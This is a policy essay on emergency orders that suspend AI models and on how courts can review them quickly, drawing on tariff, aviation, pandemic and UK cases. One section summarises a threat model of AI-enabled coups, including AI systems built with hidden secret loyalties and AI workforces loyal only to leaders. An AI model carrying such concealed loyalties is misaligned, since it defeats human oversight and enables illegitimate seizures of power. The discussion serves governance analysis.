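*The Executive Unbound*, by the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, is the best-known defence of leaving crises to the executive. Posner (2020) summarises their reasoning in *The Executive Unbound, Pandemic Edition*. In a crisis the public demands quick action and nobody is sure what will work. Legislators and judges are aware of their own ignorance, so they have "no real choice but to hand the reins to the executive". Posner and Vermeule argue that public opinion, elections and rival parties still constrain a president, and that reformers should try to strengthen those constraints instead of reviving legal ones.

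The June order gives this view some support. More than 80 security specialists publicly called the shutdown reckless, and Commerce lifted the order after 18 days without a ruling from any judge. But negotiation did not settle whether the order was lawful. According to Maldonado, it also produced no published standard for what had triggered the order or what had satisfied the government, so the next developer has little guidance.

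By March 2020, Posner had written that the book's optimism was "less sustainable" in the Trump era and that Congress could not take back emergency powers without a veto-proof majority. Opponents need two-thirds of both houses because Congress can end a declared national emergency only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Politics is an even weaker check when an order harms a single company, because voters judge a president on many things at once and a 45-day suspension may end long before they vote.

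Political checks may also work better with courts than without them. *The Efficacy of Judicial Review* (Driscoll, 2025) draws on survey experiments in the United States, Germany, Hungary and Poland, which indicate that independent courts can help citizens punish leaders who exceed constitutional limits, while weak courts cannot. The experiments measured survey answers rather than votes, and few people would pay attention to a trial judge's ruling on a software suspension. Still, the public needs a credible way to learn that an order was unlawful, and the developer's own statement will not convince many people.

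### What officials could do with an unreviewable order

Officials could use an unreviewable power to punish a company they dislike. Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit concluded the opposite. If a statute had effectively barred constitutional claims, no court could have considered whether the government had retaliated.

The threat of an order may be useful to officials even if they never issue one. Suppose an official privately warns a developer that its next model "may raise concerns". The developer might then drop a lawsuit, accept a contract term it had refused, or change how its model answers political questions. The threat is weaker if the developer can ask a judge to block an order the day after it is issued.

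The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus uses the term *legal black hole* for a situation in which the law places no limits on officials. In a *grey hole*, limits exist but are too weak to stop the government from doing as it pleases. On this view, an "urgent danger" limit that no court can enforce is effectively no limit. Lord Wilberforce made the same point in *Anisminic*.

Many officials obey statutes without a judge's supervision, and government lawyers tell them when a plan is illegal. But officials take that advice more seriously when the lawyer can add that the government would lose in court. Without that risk, a determined senior official can ignore the lawyer or find a more agreeable one.

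Dyzenhaus thinks grey holes are worse than black ones, because weak review makes lawless action look lawful. This complicates the case for judicial review, since a judge who approves every AI order may leave a developer worse off than no review would, by letting the government say that a court agreed. Vermeule has argued that American administrative law will always contain such holes, because standards like "arbitrary and capricious" are loose enough for judges to apply leniently in a crisis.

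Both may be right about how judges behave, but as long as courts keep jurisdiction, a later judge can tighten a loose standard. That is a good reason to prefer weak review to none, provided that judges say openly when they are deferring.

### From emergency orders to control over AI

A larger fear is that a government could use emergency orders to gain control over advanced AI, and then use the AI to keep itself in power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, set out how a small group might seize power in this way. Today even dictators rely on others, such as soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. Advanced AI could do their work, and the authors identify three dangers:

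1. Institutional leaders could have an AI workforce that is loyal only to them.
2. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that are hard to detect.
3. A few people could gain exclusive access to AI that surpasses human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks.

The paper's summary for the research organisation Forethought lists heads of state among the people most likely to lead such a coup, along with military officials and the leaders of AI projects.

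Emergency orders could contribute most directly to the third danger. The Administrator could stop a developer from releasing its strongest model to the public while government agencies kept using it. Or the Administrator could suspend one supplier after another until only the most cooperative was left. By contrast, Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share frontier systems with multiple stakeholders and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Each suspension might look reasonable on its own, so a judge who saw only one might miss the pattern. But a series of lawsuits would at least leave a public record of the government's reasons, which journalists and legislators could compare.

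The same theory also supports strong emergency powers, because it includes company leaders among the people who might try to seize power. If a chief executive were using an unreleased model to prepare a takeover, the government would need to shut the model down immediately and would not want the company's lawyers to get it switched back on over a procedural mistake. However, few judges would grant a stay in those circumstances if the government had any evidence.

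Courts would be of little use once a coup was well under way. A ruling works because officials, police and companies obey it, so a leader who had replaced them with AI systems could ignore it. Judicial review could help earlier, when the abuse is still a dubious order against a competitor. No AI-enabled coup has happened, so this argument rests on a plausible mechanism rather than data.

Winter and Bullock (2026) share this worry in *Radical Optionality*, calling emergency powers "a double-edged sword." They deliberately do not propose radically expanding these powers, even though the classic AI catastrophes would require fast executive action. They rely on oversight by Congress and the White House to restrain overzealous regulators. That could work against a rogue agency, but White House oversight does not protect against an emergency order that the White House itself wants.

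### Evidence from other countries

*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali 2022) examines how often governments break their own constitutions during emergencies. It covers 853 emergency declarations and identifies 115 of them, about 13 percent, as unlawful. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to violate the constitution, and unlawful emergencies were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters. In a subset of 97 emergencies, unlawful ones were more common where the constitution allowed emergencies on more grounds.

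These results suggest that officials do exploit emergencies, and that loosely worded triggers make it easier. An AI statute that let the Administrator act against any "risk" would have such a trigger. But unlawful emergencies were more likely where a second legislative chamber had to approve the declaration. The extra requirement might tempt governments to cut corners, or it might only create one more rule to break. Either way, an unlawful emergency is not always harmful, and officials may not follow the safeguards added to a statute.

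The pandemic results are more troubling for supporters of judicial review. About half the world's governments declared emergencies in the spring of 2020. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies. They also found that a better rule of law and more permissive emergency provisions both contributed to a higher risk of unlawful behaviour. If good courts deterred abuse, one might expect a better rule of law to lower that risk.

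There are less damaging explanations. Violations may be easier to detect in countries with independent courts and a free press. Democratic governments may also have rushed, expecting voters to forgive a missed formality during a pandemic. And a count of unlawful emergencies does not show how quickly courts corrected them. Even so, these data do not support the claim that open courts prevent abuse. They also do not show that closing courts would be safe, because a national rule-of-law score cannot isolate the effect of a clause that shields one kind of order.

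Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020), in *The Bound Executive*, looked more directly at what courts did, surveying more than 100 countries early in the pandemic. They recorded the legal basis for each government's response and whether courts, legislatures and local governments had pushed back. Courts in many countries insisted that governments follow the proper procedure for declaring an emergency, and weighed restrictions on rights against public health. Some ordered governments to do more against the virus. In a shorter account, Ginsburg and Versteeg add that courts supervised decisions to postpone elections.

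The survey is strong evidence that judges do not always step aside in a crisis, but weaker evidence that their involvement improved the results. It argues that checks and balances produce more reasoned and legitimate responses, yet finding that courts intervened does not show that fewer people died or that restrictions were wiser.

Ginsburg and Versteeg also warn that pandemics differ from national security crises. A pandemic moves slowly, information about it is scattered, and the national government needs local authorities to carry out its policies. An order to switch off one model is much closer to a national security decision, because a single official can issue it in an afternoon. But it resembles a pandemic measure in that the developer holds much of the information about how its safeguards work, so an official who consults nobody else may get the facts wrong.

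### The tariff cases

American courts faced a more direct test in 2025. IEEPA, the sanctions statute that Legion cited against the June order, lets the President "regulate" imports after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. In February President Trump used it to announce tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China, largely because of illegal drugs. On 2 April he announced tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from almost every trading partner, citing the trade deficit. No president had used IEEPA for tariffs since Congress passed it in 1977. Five small businesses and 12 states challenged the tariffs in the Court of International Trade, a specialist federal court.

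| Date | Event | Days since the worldwide tariffs were announced |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April 2025 | Trump announces the worldwide tariffs | 0 |
| 28 May 2025 | The trade court rules against the tariffs | 56 |
| 29 August 2025 | The appeals court largely agrees | 149 |
| 20 February 2026 | The Supreme Court rules against the tariffs | 324 |

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that a power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them. The ruling came 384 days after Trump announced the first tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026) explains that the tariffs stayed in effect because the lower courts had paused their own decisions. Importers therefore kept paying them for 268 days after a court first held them unlawful.

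This should reassure anyone who fears that judges will be too quick to strike down emergency measures, but it should worry a developer, since 324 days is more than seven times the length of a 45-day order. The trade court ruled quickly, 44 days after the small businesses sued, and the appeals took up most of the time. Importers, unlike a developer that has lost sales, could also hope to get their money back, though the Supreme Court did not address refunds.

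Two other small businesses sued in the federal district court in Washington and won a preliminary injunction. The Supreme Court ordered that court to dismiss their case because an exclusive forum clause gave jurisdiction only to the trade court. If nobody had sued in the trade court, the justices would have had to dismiss the only challenge before them, however strong it was.

The tariff case shows what a bar on judicial review could prevent, but not how judges would respond to one, because IEEPA does not bar courts from reviewing tariffs. The government argued that the emergency declaration was unreviewable. Chief Justice Roberts replied that, on the government's reading of the statute, only a veto-proof majority in Congress could restrain the President. He also quoted a 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still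 in force, including one declared over four decades ago. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion.

The Court did not have to decide whether judges could review the emergency itself, because the challengers won on the meaning of "regulate". A clause barring review of "any action" under IEEPA might have blocked that argument too. But judges are unusually well suited to resolving a dispute over one word that affects the whole economy, so the result is weak evidence of how they would handle a disagreement over a single model's safety tests.

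### If judges will defer anyway

The hardest objection to answer is that preclusion may make little difference. If judges nearly always side with the government in emergencies, precluding review saves almost no time and removes almost no protection. *Executive overreach and underreach in the pandemic* gives a reason to expect such deference. The chapter says emergencies let leaders consolidate power "just when parliaments and courts are least keen to take responsibility".

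American judges began the pandemic much as that account predicts. *Emergency Powers During a Viral Pandemic* describes their early approach as deferential to "politically accountable officials". In May 2020 the Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to lift California's limits on church attendance. In November it blocked New York's limits by the same margin. Justice Barrett had replaced Justice Ginsburg in between, so the change shows that deference can depend on who is on the bench, not necessarily that judges become bolder as an emergency continues. Deference is therefore unreliable both as a substitute for a preclusion clause and as protection for a developer.

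Some courts ruled against emergency powers during the COVID-19 pandemic, although Posner had predicted in March 2020 that courts would not block even the most intrusive restrictions "unless the evidence of abuse is overwhelming". Wisconsin's highest court struck down the state's stay-at-home order in May 2020, and Michigan's ruled against its governor's emergency powers in October. *Emergency Powers and State Legislative Capacity During the COVID-19 Pandemic* discusses both states as prominent examples of courts resisting broad delegations of power. Both disputes were about who had the legal authority to act, so the judges did not need to decide how dangerous the virus was.

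Judicial deference weakens the case for preclusion more than the case for review. If judges defer whenever the government has a plausible reason for an order, a preclusion clause mainly changes the outcome for orders without such a reason, which are the orders that most need review. This argument holds only if judges can tell good orders from bad ones.

Suppose officials issue 100 emergency orders, 90 lawful and 10 unlawful. A deferential but perceptive judge who stays 1 percent of the lawful orders and 20 percent of the unlawful ones will stay about one lawful order and two unlawful ones. A judge who cannot tell them apart and stays 10 percent of each will stay nine lawful orders and one unlawful one. Closing the courts looks foolish with the first judge but sensible with the second, especially if one of the nine lawful orders restricted a truly dangerous model.

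Nobody knows which judge is more realistic for disputes over AI safety tests, because courts have decided too few of them. Judges routinely decide what a statute authorises, so on those questions they are likely to resemble the first judge. A legislature worried about technical mistakes therefore has some reason to limit review of the Administrator's factual findings, but much less reason to stop courts from deciding whether the Administrator had the power to act.

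### When the government loses and carries on

A government that loses in court may impose similar measures under another law. Within three days of losing the tariff case, President Trump proclaimed new tariffs under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. The Congressional Research Service notes that the new proclamation again cited large trade deficits. Yet the government had earlier told the appeals court that Section 122 did not have "any obvious application" to an emergency arising from such deficits. In Michigan, the state health department reissued many pandemic restrictions under another law within days of the governor's defeat in court.

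A developer could face the same tactic. It might win a stay of a suspension order, then receive an export letter the next morning and have to start over. But losing the tariff case still pushed the President towards a power with limits set by Congress. Under IEEPA, he had claimed the power to impose tariffs of any size for any length of time, and the total rate on most Chinese goods at one point reached 145 percent. Section 122 caps its tariffs at 15 percent and 150 days.

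Governments can also retaliate against courts. *Judicial Independence and Court Curbing* (Versteeg, 2026) describes how governments around the world have tried to reduce judges' powers after unfavourable rulings. Israel's courts have successfully resisted, although attempts to limit their independence continue. A legislature that resents a ruling on one AI order could pass a preclusion clause covering the next. Judges who foresee this may be cautious about when they rule against the government, which is another reason to expect deference.

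A preclusion clause lets an Administrator keep an unlawful suspension in force without disobeying a court. With the courts open, keeping it in force would mean openly defying a judge's order. The Administrator may still do that, since judges have no troops to enforce the order, but the agency's staff and the cloud company hosting the model can read it too and must decide whom to obey.

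## Ways to act quickly with the courts open

An emergency order can take effect within minutes while every court stays open, although speed is the main argument for preclusion clauses. Much of the delay in regulating AI also comes before anyone sues. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) reports that a US agency can need 208 days just to get approval to collect information from companies, and urges Congress to exempt AI regulators from that procedure and from the usual public comment period. Such an exemption lets officials act faster without weakening judicial review, unless it also covers the APA's chapter on judicial review, as the export statute's exemption does.

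Once an order is in force, a judge may suspend it even though it is needed, or may take so long to rule that an unlawful order stays in force until it expires. Most ways of acting quickly reduce one of these risks but increase the other.

### Immediate effect and no automatic stay

In some procedures, filing an appeal suspends the decision. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revokes a pilot's certificate in ordinary circumstances, for example, the pilot can keep flying during the appeal. A legislature can prevent this for emergency orders with one sentence, like the one in the Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978 that covers the energy regulator's ordinary orders. Under that provision (*15 USC 3416*), neither a request for reconsideration nor a petition to an appeals court suspends an order unless the regulator or the court specifically decides to suspend it. The FRONTIER Act bill has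 a similar provision.

Such a provision keeps a dangerous model shut down from the first hour without taking any power from the court. But the developer bears all the losses from the delay, and nothing requires the judge to rule quickly.

### A higher threshold for a stay

A legislature that fears mistaken stays can make them harder to get. In aviation law, an appeals court must only give the agency reasonable notice and find "good cause" before it stays an order (49 U.S.C. 46110). Immigration law is much stricter. A court may not "enjoin" a deportation unless the person shows by clear and convincing evidence that the law prohibits it (8 U.S.C. 1252(f)(2)). However, a drafter who wants to restrict stays has to mention them. The Supreme Court held in *Nken v. Holder* (2009) that the immigration rule does not apply to a stay during an appeal, because a stay suspends the order itself while an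 injunction directs an official's conduct.

British judges have themselves raised the threshold for suspending government decisions in national security cases. In June 2025 the Home Secretary decided to ban the protest group Palestine Action as a terrorist organisation, after people broke into an air force base and damaged two aircraft. Huda Ammori, one of the group's founders, sued late on Friday 27 June, and the High Court (2025) heard her request to suspend the ban a week later. Mr Justice Chamberlain required something "very compelling" to outweigh the risk to the public and refused the request at 5.30 p.m. The Court of Appeal heard an hour of argument that evening in *Huda Ammori, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State* (Carr, Lewis and Edis, 2025) and also refused to intervene, at 10.25 p.m. The ban took effect after midnight.

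Two courts had ruled within five hours, so judges can act quickly enough in an emergency when they have to. But the High Court had no time to arrange the closed procedure that lets a judge examine secret evidence, so Chamberlain had to assess the danger largely from the government's public statements.

In February 2026 the High Court held that the ban was disproportionate (Michigan Public, 2026), but the Court of Appeal (2026) ruled for the government in June. A lower threshold might therefore have suspended the ban for months before a higher court upheld it. If the February ruling had stood, the existing threshold would have kept an unlawful ban in force for more than seven months.

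For an AI order, a drafter could apply the higher threshold only to disputes about how dangerous the model is, and keep the ordinary test for questions about what the statute allows.

### Deadlines and the aviation precedent

A legislature can also set deadlines for courts to rule. Federal appeals courts have 30 days to decide an appeal by a witness jailed for refusing to testify (28 U.S.C. 1826(b)). But the statute sets no consequence for missing the deadline, and an AI statute with the same gap could leave a model shut off indefinitely.

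Aviation law sets tighter deadlines, though for a tribunal instead of a court. An emergency revocation of a pilot's or airline's certificate takes effect at once. The holder can challenge it before the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA. The NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals* sets out the timetable:

1. The holder has two days after receiving the order to dispute that there is an emergency.
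2. The NTSB rules on that question within five days.
3. The holder has ten days to appeal against the revocation itself.
4. The hearing on that appeal must finish within 30 days.

If the NTSB's judge finds no emergency, the revocation is suspended until the appeal ends, under the rule FindLaw reproduces. A grounded airline learns within about a week whether it can fly in the meantime, long before anyone decides whether it broke the safety rules. An AI statute could likewise separate the two questions, because whether an order must take effect immediately is a narrower question than whether the model is safe.

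The losing side cannot appeal the judge's emergency ruling to the full Board. But the Board may comment on that ruling when it decides the main appeal, and under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) those comments bind future cases. Even a short emergency can therefore produce a precedent, though the June order on Anthropic's models produced none.

Courts have reviewed the declaration of emergency too. In April 1996 the FAA revoked the certificate of Excalibur, a small air carrier, alleging among other things that it had used pilots without the required competency checks. Excalibur went to court in May, arguing that there was no emergency because it had already sold its aircraft. In *Excalibur Aviation, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1997), the Eighth Circuit agreed with other federal appeals courts that a court may review such a declaration immediately and stay the order if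 the declaration was arbitrary.

Excalibur still lost. The court had refused a stay, and the dispute about the emergency became moot when the NTSB upheld the revocation in June. The judges refused to apply the exception for disputes that end too quickly for review, because the NTSB had 60 days to decide an appeal and they thought this "ample time" to seek a stay. Excalibur had waited more than a month to sue. A developer under a 45-day order should sue on the first day, because a court that follows this reasoning may hold any delay against it.

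The remaining danger is that a rushed decision will be wrong. Five days may be enough to check whether an airline still has aircraft, but specialists can disagree for months about a model's abilities. AI also has no established equivalent of the NTSB, and a hearing officer appointed by the Administrator would not be an adequate substitute.

### Orders that lapse unless someone confirms them

An expiry date limits the harm from a slow court, but the protection depends largely on who can extend the order. Under *49 USC 20104*, an emergency railway safety order lapses after 30 days if a requested review is still unfinished, unless the Transportation Secretary determines in writing that the emergency still exists. The Secretary must therefore reassess the emergency to keep the order in force, but doesn't need anyone independent to agree.

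Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, emergency regulations need Parliament's approval within seven days. This requirement makes politicians take responsibility for the decision, but it does not test the evidence. Parliament's approval may also weaken a later lawsuit. Both houses had approved the Palestine Action ban before the courts heard the case. Carr and colleagues held that judges should give weight to the public interest in carrying out a policy, particularly when Parliament has approved the order.

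Under America's Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the Attorney General can authorise emergency wiretapping of a suspected spy immediately but must apply to a special court within seven days. The surveillance must stop if the court refuses or has not approved it by then (50 U.S.C. 1805(e)). The target does not have to sue to get this review, but usually does not know about the surveillance, so the judge hears only the government's side. An AI developer would know about an order against it and could answer the government's evidence.

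If an order lapses unless a court confirms it, delay by the judge hurts the government instead of the party subject to the order. A dangerous model could return to use because the judge was ill or could not absorb complicated evidence in a week. Giving the judge a short extension reduces that risk without letting the Administrator prolong the order alone.

### Natural gas: one court and no early relief

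The emergency powers in the Natural Gas Policy Act are much less favorable to a challenger. Under the U.S. Code's *Declaration of emergency*, the President may declare a gas supply emergency after finding that a severe shortage exists or is imminent and that alternatives have been exhausted as far as practicable. The President can then order pipelines to carry emergency supplies and decide who gets the gas.

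Every challenge to these emergency measures goes to the Federal Circuit, a specialist appeals court in Washington. Before final judgment, "no court shall have jurisdiction" to stay or delay the measures.

| | Aviation certificates | Natural gas emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| First independent ruling | Within five days of a request | No deadline |
| Stay before the final decision | Available | Forbidden |
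| Full decision | NTSB has 60 days | No deadline for the court |
| Expiry | None for a revocation | Declaration ends after 120 days, but the President can extend it |

The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's petition against the Pentagon. At that pace, a gas emergency that the President did not extend would end 80 days before the ruling. The ban on stays is easier to defend for gas, because pipelines connect many regions and a stay for one company could leave another region short. Staying an order against one AI developer does not raise that problem. A drafter could send all challenges to a single court, which prevents conflicting rulings, and still let that court grant stays.

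### Leaving an unlawful order in force for a set time

A judge who thinks an order is unlawful may still hesitate to strike it down if the model might cause harm within hours. Since July 2022, section 29A of the *Senior Courts Act 1981* has allowed English judges to quash a decision (set it aside) but postpone the effect to a fixed date and attach conditions. The law treats the decision as valid until that date. The quashing then applies retrospectively, unless the judge has also limited its retrospective effect.

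The UK Supreme Court refused to suspend a quashing order in *Ahmed v HM Treasury* (2010), a case about freezing suspected terrorists' assets. It reasoned that a suspension would achieve nothing because the freezing orders had never been valid. Section 29A removes that obstacle.

Chamberlain used the new power in 2023, in a case about children who arrive in England alone to seek asylum. Kent County Council had capped the number it would look after, and the Home Office was routinely putting the others in hotels. Both practices were unlawful, but an immediate stop would have prevented the children in hotels from moving into other councils' care. He postponed the quashing for three weeks, imposed strict conditions and held further hearings to check progress, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Suspended quashing orders and rolling judicial review*. Kohli and Calzavara (2026), in *Remedies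 in Judicial Review*, call this the only known use of a suspended quashing order in a civil case.

If a British minister suspended a model without reading the developer's evidence about its safeguards, a judge could quash the order with effect from three weeks later. The judge could also require a new decision by then and let security researchers use the model in the meantime. The developer would win its case but lose another $8.4 million, at the $400,000 a day in the earlier example, probably without compensation. Kohli and Calzavara advise lawyers to resist suspension of a quashing order where it "simply prolongs unlawful conduct".

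An ordinary stay pending appeal can last much longer. In *Huda Ammori -v- Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the High Court quashed the Palestine Action ban on 25 February but stayed its order until the appeal. The ban was still in force 110 days later, when the government won. Section 29A at least requires the judge to choose a date, although a judge can change it later.

### A proposal from July 2026

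The June shutdown prompted a more detailed proposal from Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy organisation. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls on Congress to create an independent AI security agency. The agency would spend up to 72 hours checking a reported threat and could then issue a temporary order. Independent evaluators would test the claim, and the agency would have to issue a written determination within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof, and an order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. The remedy would have to fit the danger, so a narrow jailbreak might lead only to a patch and monitoring.

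Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough because the agency would be checking one specific claim against results from its own pre-release tests. That is plausible for a model the agency has already examined, but less so for one it has never seen. The existing federal testing centre has only about 30 staff. The model would also stay available during the check. In June the government acted about a day after Amazon's warning.

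The proposal includes judicial review but sets no deadline for the court. If the agency met all its deadlines and the court took six months to rule, the developer would be little better off than under a delay clause.

### Fourteen days for the hypothetical order

A statute could combine several of these devices for the Administrator's order suspending the developer's newest model:

1. The order takes effect on delivery, with written findings, and a lawsuit does not suspend it automatically.
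2. Within two days, the Administrator must ask one named district court to confirm the order and must hand over the evidence. The judge can examine classified material in private from the start.
3. The judge has seven days to rule and may take up to five more by giving written reasons.
4. The judge decides independently what the statute allows, but accepts the Administrator's view of the danger if the evidence reasonably supports it.
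5. If the Administrator or the judge misses a deadline, the order lapses.
6. A confirmed order ends on day 45 unless the judge confirms a new one.

The model could be off for at most 14 days (2 + 7 + 5) before a judge ruled. At $400,000 a day, that would cost the developer $5.6 million, compared with $18 million for a 45-day order that no court could review. If the model's income were declining, as in the earlier example, the two costs would be about $10.8 million and $31.5 million.

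By day 14 the judge could confirm the suspension of the model's release but strike out the ban on internal use, which the statute does not authorise. The judge could also decide whether the Administrator needed the Senate's consent. The Administrator would have to explain why tests with the safeguards switched off are relevant to the model that customers use. The speech complaint would probably take longer because the developer needs officials' emails. It should therefore continue as an ordinary lawsuit even if the judge confirms the order.

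A judge could still rule wrongly or too late on a dangerous model. The statute could therefore forbid the developer to publish the model's weights until the case ends, even if the order lapses, because publication can't be undone. This ban would be a small burden on a company that sells access through its own service, but a serious one on a company that normally publishes its weights, and the 14-day limit would help that second company much less.

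If the government lost, it could also ask to pause the ruling while it appealed, as it did in the tariff cases. The statute could limit that pause to three days unless the appeals court extends it. The model would then be off for at most 17 days before an appeals court had to decide whether to keep it off.
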